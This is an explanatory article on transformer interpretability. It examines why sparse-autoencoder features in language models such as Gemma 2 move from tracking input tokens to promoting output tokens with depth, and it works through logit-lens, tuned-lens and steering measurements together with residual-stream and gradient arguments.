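# Why transformer features shift from input-tuned to output-tuned with depth: the role of the embedding and unembedding

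## The residual stream and its two ends

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. The input passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3. Researchers have noticed that the components of these layers change regularly with depth, from mostly responding to particular input tokens in early layers to mostly making particular output tokens more or less likely in late layers.

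One explanation for this shift with depth is what the first and last layers connect to. The first layers receive little besides an entry from a table of input tokens, the embedding. The last layers' output goes straight into a second table, the unembedding, which turns it into scores for output tokens. Judging this explanation requires knowing what the two tables contain and what happens between them.

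### From one token to the next

If each word in "She poured the tea into the cup" is one token, a decoder-only transformer (the type that includes the GPT and Llama models) keeps one vector for the position of "tea" and changes it from layer to layer. The vector has a fixed length d. In the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, d is 1,600 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

The starting value comes from the embedding matrix, W_E, a table with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for "tea", and that row is the first vector, h₀. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position in the text. Nothing below depends on it.)

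Each layer then computes two further vectors. Its attention block draws on the vectors at this position and at earlier ones, and so can bring in information about "She" or "poured". It cannot draw on "into" or anything later. Its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of neurons) works on the vector at this position alone. The model adds both results to what was there before:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

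where $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention block in layer ℓ and $m_\ell$ that of the MLP block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and a block "reads" from it by a linear projection and "writes" to it by addition. Whatever a block has written stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it, and the last vector is therefore the embedding of "tea" plus everything that the blocks have added. Plain addition is the standard design, though *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which the next state is a learned weighted combination of states from several depths.

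After the last layer, L, the model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This table too has one row of d numbers per token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole step in one line:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Here LN is the final normalisation. The product $W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)$ is a list of logits, one score per token. Each score is the dot product of that token's row in $W_U$ with the normalised vector. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A token gets a high probability if its row aligns closely with the normalised vector and other tokens' rows align with it less.

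At each position, a transformer takes in one token and has to predict the next. The vector at the position of "tea" begins as the row for "tea" in W_E, and by the last layer it should point towards the row for "into" in W_U. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, trace this offset to training, which processes all positions in parallel and rewards a good prediction of the following token at each one, while the residual connections keep carrying the current token. A vector about "tea" therefore has to become a vector about what follows "tea", but the architecture does not fix where in the network this happens.

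Elhage and colleagues illustrate the offset with a model that has no layers. It multiplies the current token's row of W_E directly by W_U. It has no access to earlier words, so it can at best approximate bigram statistics, which measure how often each token follows the current one in ordinary text. Given "Barack", it should favour "Obama". W_U is therefore not the inverse of W_E, despite being called the unembedding. An inverse would turn "Barack" back into "Barack", which is rarely the right prediction.

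Since both tables have the same shape, a model can use one matrix for both (tied embeddings, W_U = W_E) or learn two separate matrices (untied embeddings). Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the embedding matrices hold over 73 per cent of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a small research model, but only about 9 per cent in the version with 2.8 billion. GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) also lists Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 as tied. OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 use untied embeddings. Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied ones from 8 billion. In a tied model, the row for "tea" is both an input to the first layer and the target at every position where "tea" comes next. Researchers disagree about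 whether this dual role causes or distorts the depth gradient.

### Features and their two directions

The components whose behaviour changes with depth are features. A feature, as the word is used here, is a unit with a condition under which it activates and a direction that it adds to the stream when it does. The simplest case is a neuron in an MLP block. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which makes 6,400 per layer in the largest GPT-2. In the older, ungated design each neuron has an input weight vector and an output weight vector, and it contributes

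$$\sigma\big(w_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h) + b\big)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

to the stream, where b is a constant and the function σ reduces negative values to zero or close to it. The vector $w_{\text{in}}$ is the neuron's read direction: the more of it the stream contains, the more strongly the neuron activates. The vector $w_{\text{out}}$ is its write direction. (Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two such readings together and so have two input vectors.)

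Training sets a neuron's read and write vectors separately, and they need not resemble each other. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the example of a residual stream that already represents the prediction "review". A neuron that reads this direction can write in the same direction and strengthen the prediction, write in the opposite direction and weaken it, or write something unrelated. The example also shows that a read direction does not have to concern the input, because a late neuron may well activate on a prediction that earlier blocks have built.

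A feature can therefore be described by what activates it or by what it promotes, and sometimes both descriptions are necessary. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Neither description explains much alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

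More often, one side gives the better description. Imagine a neuron that activates on "Monday", "Tuesday" and the other names of days, wherever they occur, and writes a direction that later blocks use as a sign that the current token names a day. This feature is input-tuned, because a short list covers all the tokens that activate it. A list of the tokens it makes more likely would be long and uninformative, since many tokens can follow the name of a day, including a comma, "morning" and "the".

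A neuron might activate on "of" in "a cup of", on "some" in "would you like some" and on "green" in "a packet of green". These tokens have nothing in common, but "tea" would be a good continuation in all three places, and the neuron's write direction lies close to the row for "tea" in W_U. This is an output-tuned feature. The two labels concern how we describe a feature, and every feature still has both a read direction and a write direction. A neuron that activates only on "Barack" and promotes only "Obama" would fit both labels, while a neuron deep in the network that passes some abstract property of the paragraph to later blocks might fit neither.

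A write can affect the logits directly, through the unembedding, and indirectly, through later blocks that read it. The weekday neuron's effect is almost entirely indirect, while the "tea" neuron's is mostly direct.

### Three tools for reading the stream

Single neurons are awkward objects of study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained model meant to get around this. It takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, it does so in two steps:

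$$a(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards x and most entries of a to zero. Each entry is one unit, with its read direction given by a row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ and its write direction by a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. The SAEs that Arad and colleagues use for the Gemma 2 models have about 16,000 units per layer. An SAE is a description fitted to the language model afterwards, and the model itself contains no such units. When an SAE is fitted to the stream, its "write" is a direction that the model's own blocks had already put there.

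The logit lens gives a view of the stream in terms of tokens. A writer under the name nostalgebraist introduced it for GPT-2, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). One takes the vector from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the last:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary at layer ℓ. Applying the same operation to a feature's write direction instead of $h_\ell$ gives the tokens that the feature would promote if nothing later read it. Arad and colleagues call a feature an input feature if the tokens that activate it most strongly also appear at the top of this logit-lens list, and an output feature if amplifying it raises the probability of the tokens on the list. This definition of an input feature is narrower than "input-tuned" as defined above. For example, the imaginary weekday neuron would meet it only if its write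 direction also promoted the names of weekdays.

Anyone who uses the logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the final one, so that a direction W_U maps to "tea" at the end also represents "tea" in the middle. This could easily be false. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector arbitrarily at each layer. It would lose no information, but the lens would return nonsense. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why real transformers might keep to one set of coordinates. Each layer adds to the stream, so the vector stays as it is by default, whereas a rotation has to be learned. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are reasons to expect neighbouring layers to roughly agree, but they don't guarantee that layers as far apart as 3 and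 40 do.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, start from what the logit lens leaves out. The true logits depend on $h_\ell$ plus everything that the remaining layers add, and the lens sets all of that to zero. But later layers may add much the same vector every time, in which case zero is a poor stand-in. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, and, to allow for a change of coordinates, a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

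$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

The tuned lens's added flexibility makes it harder to tell when the model shifts from representing the current token to predicting the next one. A tuned lens fitted to the first vector can itself learn to map the embedding of "Barack" to the prediction "Obama". A sensible tuned-lens prediction at some layer therefore shows that an affine map can extract the next token from the vector, but not that the model has already turned the vector towards that token. The logit lens has no learned parts of its own, so it cannot do this conversion, but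 it may miss a prediction that is present in other coordinates.

### Why tuning should depend on depth at all

The layers of a standard transformer all have the same architecture. Each has an attention block and an MLP block with same-sized weight matrices, adds its output to the stream in the same way, and starts training from random values. Nothing in the design reserves the early layers for the input or the late ones for the output. Yet input tokens describe the neurons of layer 2, while output tokens describe those of layer 40. This contrast comes from the only difference between the layers, their position, which determines what other blocks have already written to the stream and which blocks will read it later.

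Researchers have given four accounts of the shift from input-tuned to output-tuned features. The first, which builds on the framework of Elhage and colleagues, attributes it to the embedding and unembedding. The earliest blocks read little from the stream except token embeddings, only the unembedding reads what the last block writes, and features near each end are shaped by the tokens at that end. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, and nostalgebraist before them place the change in the first layer, which turns the vector from the current token towards the next and leaves later layers to refine a guess. Lys and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that the vector stays tied to the input token until deep in the network. According to Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the middle layers are tuned to neither the input nor the output, since they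 build features of the context that only later layers convert into predictions.

Lys and colleagues measure something different from Chang and Bergen, although their findings seem to contradict each other. Chang and Bergen fit linear maps from each layer to the input embeddings and to the final activations, and measure how much rotation each map requires. Lys and colleagues compare the vector with the token embeddings directly, without fitting a map.

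## How feature tuning changes with depth: the measurements

Measuring the depth gradient requires one score for how closely a feature follows the input and another for how strongly it drives the output. Arad and colleagues defined both scores and computed them for 100 randomly chosen residual-stream SAE features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers).

### The two scores

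Both scores start from the same list of tokens, K. To build it, Arad and colleagues apply the logit lens to a feature's write direction and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature activates strongly, and note the token in each sentence at which it activates most. These tokens form a collection T. The input score is the share of T that also appears in K:

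$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in K\}|}{|T|}$$

A score of 0.8 means that four in five of the tokens that most activate the feature are also tokens its write direction promotes.

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature while the model processes it. If $a_i$ is the feature's own activation and $a_{\max}$ that of the most active feature at the time, the new activation is

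$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + s\,a_{\max}$$

with a steering factor s of 10. The SAE's decoder turns the changed activations back into a stream vector, and the remaining layers run as usual. The researchers then find the token in K that now ranks highest in the model's prediction, k\*, and compute

$$P(M) = \left(1 - \frac{r(k^*)}{|V|}\right) p(k^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P(M_{\text{steered}}) - P(M)$$

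where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a token in 1,000th place loses less than half a per cent of its weight. After a neutral prompt, the unsteered term is usually close to zero. In practice, then, the output score is nearly the same as the probability that the best-placed token on the list reaches under steering.

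The later layers run after the intervention, so the output score includes indirect effects as well as direct ones. But it counts only effects on K, the tokens that the feature would raise through the unembedding alone. A feature that acts through later layers gets a high output score only if those layers happen to raise the same tokens.

### Scores from the first layer to the last

In the first half of both models, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, which begins at about layer 17 of 26 in one model and layer 28 of 42 in the other, input scores drop to near zero and output scores rise. In the layers between, both scores are typically low rather than moderate. Arad and colleagues suggest that the features there play intermediate roles.

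Both scores can also be low because the logit lens returns a meaningless list of tokens for a feature. Few of the feature's activating tokens will be on that list, and steering the feature won't promote the tokens on it, so both scores will be near zero whatever the feature does. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish a feature that represents some property of the context from one whose write direction the lens can't decode.

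Many lists are coherent even in the earliest layers, where one might expect this problem to be worst because they are furthest from the unembedding. A feature in layer 0 activates on "in" as the last piece of words such as "elastin". Its list includes "inning", "inb" and "IN", and its input score is 0.889. A feature in layer 1 activates on "Delta" in formulas, has a list of variants of "delta", and scores 0.867. Such matches are very unlikely to be noise, but they may be partly due to Gemma's tied embeddings, since a direction close to a token's embedding is then also close to that token's row in W_U. The stream after layer 0 still contains the embedding, so some of these features may be detecting the embedding rather than anything a block wrote.

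Work on "dead" features, which never activate on a reference dataset, suggests that features can often be activated by the tokens they promote or suppress, at least in the residual stream, where the embedding is present. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and tried to activate each one with prompts built from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. They succeeded with 62 per cent of the features from the residual stream but only 9.1 per cent of those from MLP blocks. In almost three quarters of the successes, a single such token after the start-of-text marker was enough. They don't break these results down by layer.

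### Steering with "primary" and "hair"

Arad and colleagues illustrate input-tuned and output-tuned features with one example of each, from layers 8 and 22 respectively. The layer 8 feature has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005, and its list begins with five spellings of "primary".

Arad and colleagues steer the feature on the prompt "She saw a". With little amplification, the model continues with a woman in the distance, as it would for many features. With more, it writes about a teacher responsible for teaching a woman's son. The researchers count this as no effect, though mentioning a teacher is arguably a step towards the school-related output that appears with strong amplification. At that level, the model repeats "school", with an occasional "primary" or "education". The researchers say it continues as if the previous word had been "primary".

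This feature has a large effect. It marks the current token as "primary", and later layers use that to predict what usually follows. The output score misses this effect because it measures whether the feature promotes "primary", and the model produced "school". A near-zero output score therefore means that a feature does not promote the tokens on its own list, but it may still promote other tokens.

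The layer 22 feature's list consists of spellings of "hair". Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.808. The output score means that amplifying the feature after "In my experience," gives a probability of about 80 per cent that the next token is on the list. At a well-chosen strength, the model writes a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess", but if the strength is too high, it only repeats "hair". The input score means that none of the tokens on which the feature activates most are on its list. It presumably activates on words after which "hair" is likely.

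Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts such behaviour in general by steering every feature on 50 short prompts and counting how many tokens from K appeared in each generated text. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular because the output score and the count both use K.

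AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent test. A separate language model rates each steered text for whether it contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues obtained these ratings:

| Features used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

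Without a filter, steering works better at the later layer, as expected from the depth gradient. The filter helps much more at layer 20, presumably because features that promote their own lists are rarer there, so a randomly chosen feature is less likely to be one.

Depth is still an imperfect guide to how a single feature is tuned. When the researchers restricted the first test to late layers (16 to 25 in the smaller model, 24 to 41 in the larger), the average count was about 0.8. Filtering by output score raised it again to between 1.1 and 1.4, so many late-layer features have little effect on the tokens on their lists.

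### Features that score high on both

Few features score high on both measures. In a plot of one score against the other, most lie close to one of the axes, which bears on whether input-tuned and output-tuned features are distinct types. The exceptions, which Arad and colleagues call hybrid features, behave oddly when used for steering.

One hybrid in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215. Amplifying it makes the model produce "lenses", which is further down the same list. A feature for "have" in layer 3 makes the model produce "been". In layer 17, a feature for "long" produces "term", and in layer 20, one for "mission" produces "statement". These last two features each have an input score of 0.867, while the median input score in that part of the network is near zero.

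The researchers tested this pattern with pointwise mutual information, which measures whether two tokens occur together more often than expected by chance. For features with high output scores and low input scores, the average value between the generated token and the top token of the list was negative. This would be expected if steering makes the model produce the top token itself, since a word rarely follows itself in ordinary text. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had clearly higher values, whatever their output score. The evidence is limited because there were only 100 to 200 usable token pairs per model.

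If the pattern holds, many hybrids may work like the "primary" feature, marking the current token while later layers supply its usual successor, which happens to be on the list of 20. Their output score would then partly reflect what the list contains. But a list with both "mission" and "statement" may also mean that the feature promotes the successor directly, and the output score doesn't distinguish these two mechanisms.

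### Scores for descriptions of features

These measurements cover one family of models and only SAEs of the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues include Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and they study MLP features as well as residual-stream features. But they score a language model's short description of each feature, not the feature itself.

The input test checks whether the description identifies what activates the feature. A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. The output test uses three sets of texts, one generated while amplifying the feature and two while amplifying other features chosen at random. A judge model then picks the set that fits the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

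They compare descriptions based on texts that activate the feature with descriptions based on the feature's logit-lens list. Descriptions from activating texts do better on the input test, and those from logit-lens lists do better on the output test. The logit-lens descriptions do worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improve with depth, which agrees with the rise in output scores that Arad and colleagues found.

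Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma 2 2B features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features, covered different aspects that made sense together for 23 per cent, and were unrelated for 13 per cent. For the remaining 23 per cent, the logit-lens description was more general. The 41 per cent figure seems to conflict with the rarity of hybrids, because one might expect hybrids to be common if so many features have two similar descriptions.

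However, the output score from Arad and colleagues is a stricter measure than the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. A feature gets a high output score only if it promotes a token on its own list. It passes the test if the steered text fits the feature's description better than two random alternatives do. A judge would probably match a description about primary education to a text full of "school", so the "primary" feature could pass the test despite its output score of 0.000005.

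In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same two tests and report what looks like a reversal of the depth gradient. They trained a language model to describe a feature directly from its write direction, and scored the descriptions at five depths of Gemma 2 9B. In this paper, the input and output scores are the shares of descriptions that pass each test. Both scores were highest at 30 per cent depth (layer 12) and dipped at 50 per cent (layer 20). From 70 to 90 per cent depth, the input score stayed above 80 per cent, while the output score fell to its lowest value.

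These scores have the same names as those of Arad and colleagues, but they measure how good an explanation is. For example, the "hair" feature has an input score of 0 by Arad and colleagues' measure, because the words that activate it are not on its list, but a good description of those words would still pass the input test of He and colleagues. High input scores at 90 per cent depth therefore mean that we can describe what activates late features, not that these features are input-tuned.

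The falling output score probably has to do with how He and colleagues trained their model. The model first learned to imitate feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. Those descriptions are based on texts that activate the feature. A second stage rewarded descriptions that another model could use to write texts that activated the feature. Neither stage rewarded the model for correctly describing what the feature promotes.

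A model with this training learns to describe what activates a feature. In an early layer, that description may also pass the output test, because amplifying a feature for "primary" yields text about schools. In a late layer, the words that activate a feature often differ from the words it promotes, so a description of what activates it is little help in predicting its output. The depth gradient would then explain the decline at 90 per cent depth. He and colleagues conclude only that describing how a feature influences the final prediction becomes harder in deep layers.

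One of their experiments supports the explanation from training. At layer 12, they used the activation reward to choose among candidate descriptions for each feature, and varied the number of candidates. With 10 candidates instead of 2, the descriptions had a lower output score but led to texts that activated the feature more reliably. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' logit-lens descriptions show the opposite trend, improving with depth on the output test. This also fits the explanation, though the two groups produced their descriptions in different ways.

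The evidence for the decline is limited in any case. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, He and colleagues report nearly the same output score at layer 15 (76 per cent) and layer 25 (77 per cent). The dip halfway through the network looks more robust. In Gemma 2 27B, the input score drops from about 83 per cent at layer 10 to 51 per cent at layer 22, and the output score drops from 68 to 38 per cent, not far above chance. Both of Arad and colleagues' scores are also low just past the halfway point.

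### Token-level features in deep layers

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) find that features with simple triggers, such as a punctuation mark, are spread across depth. Such features would be expected mainly in early layers if early features respond to tokens and late ones do not. An SAE usually covers a single layer, but theirs covers layers 3 to 11 of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. For each position in a text, they give the SAE the vector from one of these layers.

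The choice depends on how much each layer's vector matters to the prediction of the next token, $x_{t+1}$:

$$s_\ell = \big\langle \nabla_{h_\ell} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}),\; h_\ell \big\rangle$$

The dot product of the gradient and the vector estimates how much setting the vector to zero would lower the log-probability of the next token. Zeng and colleagues rescale these values across layers and select the layer with the highest rescaled value.

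They then had GPT-4o sort 100 of the resulting features by what activates them, and recorded which layers the most strongly activating tokens came from. The table gives the layers' shares of these tokens in per cent. For comparison, its last row adds up the layers' shares of all positions.

| What activates the feature | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1 | 10.1 | 34.8 |
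| One concept in different words | 74.7 | 1.5 | 23.8 |
| A pattern of context or discourse | 75.7 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| Punctuation, numbers and other token-level patterns | 25.5 | 34.4 | 40.1 |
| All positions | 36.6 | 26.1 | 37.3 |

Token-level features come from the deep layers more often than any other type of feature does. One of them activates on day numbers in dates, and 47 of its 49 strongest activations are in layer 10. A word feature for "free" has all 64 of its strongest activations in layer 11.

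These shares measure where the prediction is most sensitive to the stream, but a feature may be present in many other layers. For example, information about the word "free" can enter the stream at the start and still be there at layer 11. Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction and do not offer the table as evidence against the usual view of what layers encode.

The four types also describe only what activates a feature, not which tokens it promotes, so the table can't show whether a deep feature is input-tuned. The feature for "free" activates in phrases such as "free market" and may well promote "market". It would then fit both labels, like the imaginary "Barack" neuron.

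The sample also limits these results. The candidate layers leave out the first three and the last four, where the embedding and unembedding should matter most. For 87 of the 100 features, all the strongest activations come from a single layer, so a few features can determine a whole row. When Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 100 features, GPT-4o labelled only 6 per cent as context and discourse features. The row for token-level features is also fairly close to the row for all positions, which suggests that much of the spread of token-level features comes from how the method chooses layers.

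The examples show that features with plain lexical triggers can matter to the prediction well past the middle of a network. The hybrid features for "long" and "mission" in layers 17 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B are similar cases. Arad and colleagues' curves describe the median feature of each layer, and these features are exceptions.

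## The view that the two ends shape the features near them

In the Gemma 2 models, input scores are high near the embedding and output scores are high near the unembedding. The most direct explanation is that these two token tables shape the features next to them, because what a block can read depends on the blocks before it and what it learns to write depends on the blocks after it.

### What a block can read

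Applying the update rule from the first layer onwards gives the stream after layer ℓ as the embedding plus every write so far:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

The first attention block's only input is h₀, from the current position and earlier ones, so everything it computes is a function of token embeddings (and, in GPT-2, of position). The input to the first MLP block is h₀ + a₁, where a₁ is the attention block's output, a mixture of linearly transformed embeddings.

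This lets us write down what activates a first-layer neuron. If we ignore attention, the neuron's input depends only on the current token, and the product $W_E\,w_{\text{in}}$ gives that input for every token in the vocabulary, apart from a rescaling by the normalisation. In GPT-2 this is a list of 50,257 numbers. The imaginary weekday neuron would have large numbers for "Monday" and "Tuesday" and small ones almost everywhere else. With attention, the neuron can also respond to combinations of tokens, such as "New" followed by "York". No such list exists for a neuron in layer 40, because its input depends on everything the previous 39 layers have computed from the text.

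To explain why early features are input-tuned, the argument also needs an embedding matrix in which related tokens lie close together, so that one direction can pick out a recognisable group. Any direction produces a list of 50,257 numbers, but the list is a poor description if its top tokens have nothing in common. Trained embeddings tend to place related tokens close together. For example, "is", "are", "was" and "were" lie close together in the embedding space of every model trained by Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*.

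### The embedding's shrinking share

Further along, the embedding is one term among many. Take an invented case in which the embedding has norm (length) 2 and every block writes a vector of norm 1, orthogonal to the embedding and to all other writes. The squared norms of orthogonal vectors add up, so after n writes the stream's squared norm is 4 + n, and the embedding's share of it is

$$\frac{4}{4+n}$$

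This is 50 per cent after 4 writes, 25 per cent after 12, and 4 per cent after 96.

Later writes also turn the stream less. The first write changes its direction by about 27 degrees. The 13th is added to a stream of norm 4 and turns it by 14 degrees, and the 97th turns it by less than 6. Blocks read the stream after normalisation, so only this change of direction affects them. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the norm generally tends to grow even if writes are orthogonal to the stream, and not only if they point the same way.

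In real models the norm can grow much faster than in the invented case. StefanHex and TurnTrout (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL rises by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, making it nearly five times as large. Orthogonal writes of constant size can't produce this growth, because their relative effect keeps shrinking. The blocks' outputs in GPT-2 XL grow along with the stream, but the measured outputs would still give far too little growth if they were uncorrelated with the stream, so many of them must point partly in the stream's existing direction.

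StefanHex and TurnTrout guess that models learn this growth because it is easier than cancelling old content. A block's input is normalised, so the block can't easily compute how large a vector it would have to subtract from the stream to remove something. Writing new content 4.5 per cent larger at each layer instead makes the old content relatively smaller. Something written at layer 5 would then have about a fifth of its original relative size by layer 41. Cancelling old content must be possible, though, because the norm falls at some depths in several models from EleutherAI, a research group.

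Weight decay discourages such growth because it penalises the large weights that late blocks would need to keep up with the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that the stream in Llama 3.1 70B grows faster than the blocks' outputs. Relative to the stream, the outputs stay about the same size through the first half of the network, drop sharply near the middle, and grow again in the last few layers. A steadily growing norm alone would cause a steady decline, so it can't fully explain this pattern.

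The embedding's share of the norm also doesn't show how much a feature uses the embedding. After 12 writes in the invented case, a neuron whose read direction lies exactly along the embedding would take its entire input from a quarter of the squared norm. The normalisation would halve its reading compared with a stream that holds only the embedding, but a read vector twice as long would offset that. Another neuron might read only the third write, even when the embedding dominates the stream. Early blocks can also write information about the token in new directions, so the embedding's share may shrink while the information stays.

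### What a block learns to write

Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which at each position is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. Let p be the list of predicted probabilities and y a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y. With respect to the normalised final vector, it is

$$W_U^\top (p-y) = \sum_t p_t\,u_t - u_{\text{correct}}$$

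where $u_t$ is the row for token t in W_U. Gradient descent moves the vector the opposite way, towards the row for the correct token and away from the rows of its rivals. Suppose that after "She poured the tea" a model gives "into" a probability of 60 per cent, "onto" 30 per cent and "from" 10 per cent. If "into" is correct, the push on the vector is

$$0.4\,u_{\text{into}} - 0.3\,u_{\text{onto}} - 0.1\,u_{\text{from}}$$

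The gradient must still pass back through the normalisation. For RMSNorm, a common variant that divides the vector by its root-mean-square value, the gradient at the final stream (leaving out learned scales) is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h_L\rVert}\left(I - \hat h\,\hat h^\top\right) W_U^\top (p-y), \qquad \hat h = \frac{h_L}{\lVert h_L\rVert}$$

The bracket removes the part of the gradient that would only change the vector's length. The fraction in front weakens the signal as the stream's norm grows.

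Only the unembedding reads what the last MLP block writes, so g is the complete training signal for that write. For a neuron in this block with activation s, the gradient for its write direction $w_{\text{out}}$ is s times g, added up over the training examples. A neuron that is active where "tea" comes next therefore accumulates the row for "tea" and subtracts some of the rows for likely alternatives. Its write direction comes to resemble a combination of a few rows of W_U, which makes it output-tuned. (This is only approximate, since weight decay and optimisers such as Adam change the size of each update.)

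Like the argument for the embedding, the argument for the unembedding needs a further assumption, that the contexts that activate a neuron tend to have the same few continuations. Otherwise the neuron's write direction would not favour a short list of tokens, because GPT-2 XL's unembedding has 50,257 rows in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and these rows can probably combine into any direction.

### Direct and indirect paths

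An earlier write can also change what later blocks do. To include this, number the attention and MLP blocks in one sequence from 1 to B. For each block k, let the Jacobian $J_k$ be the matrix that describes how a small change in the stream changes that block's output. The gradient just after block ℓ is then

$$g_\ell = (I+J_{\ell+1})^\top (I+J_{\ell+2})^\top \cdots (I+J_B)^\top\, g$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives g plus terms that contain one or more Jacobians. The g term is the training signal for the direct effect, and every block receives it, including the first. The other terms come from indirect effects, and the last block has none of them. According to the backward half of the argument, then, early blocks can also learn to write predictions, but late blocks have little else to learn.

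Indirect effects also reach other positions. If an early block writes something at the position of "tea", later attention blocks can carry it to "into" and "cup" and change the predictions there. What the last MLP block writes affects only the prediction at its own position.

An early write can reach the logits by many more paths than a late one. In a network with 12 blocks, a write by block 12 has one path to the logits. A write by block 1 can pass through or bypass each of the 11 blocks after it, which gives 2¹¹ or 2,048 paths, only one of which is direct. The smallest GPT-2 has 24 blocks, two in each of its 12 layers, so a write by its first block has more than eight million paths.

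Neither a path count nor the norm share shows what a model uses. If nothing in block 7 reads the direction that block 1 writes, every path through block 7 carries nothing. The product of Jacobians is a better measure. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a tool by Gurnee and colleagues that measures it, the Jacobian lens. The lens averages, over ordinary text, the effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final stream. It uses the resulting matrix to carry a vector to the final layer, then applies the unembedding. Replacing this matrix with the identity gives the logit lens, which therefore covers only the direct path. The two lenses agree at the last layer.

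### How far the constraints reach

The constraints from the embedding and unembedding are exact in only two places. The first attention block reads only embeddings, and only the unembedding reads the last MLP block's output. These constraints don't determine what happens in between. A network could satisfy both while turning the current token into a prediction in its second layer, in its second-to-last layer, or gradually across layers.

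A transformer could also rotate its coordinates across layers, as nostalgebraist pointed out. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that only the last layers have to align with W_U, so a feature in an earlier layer could be responsible for predicting "tea" while writing a direction that resembles no row of W_U. Residual connections and weight decay both make such rotations less likely.

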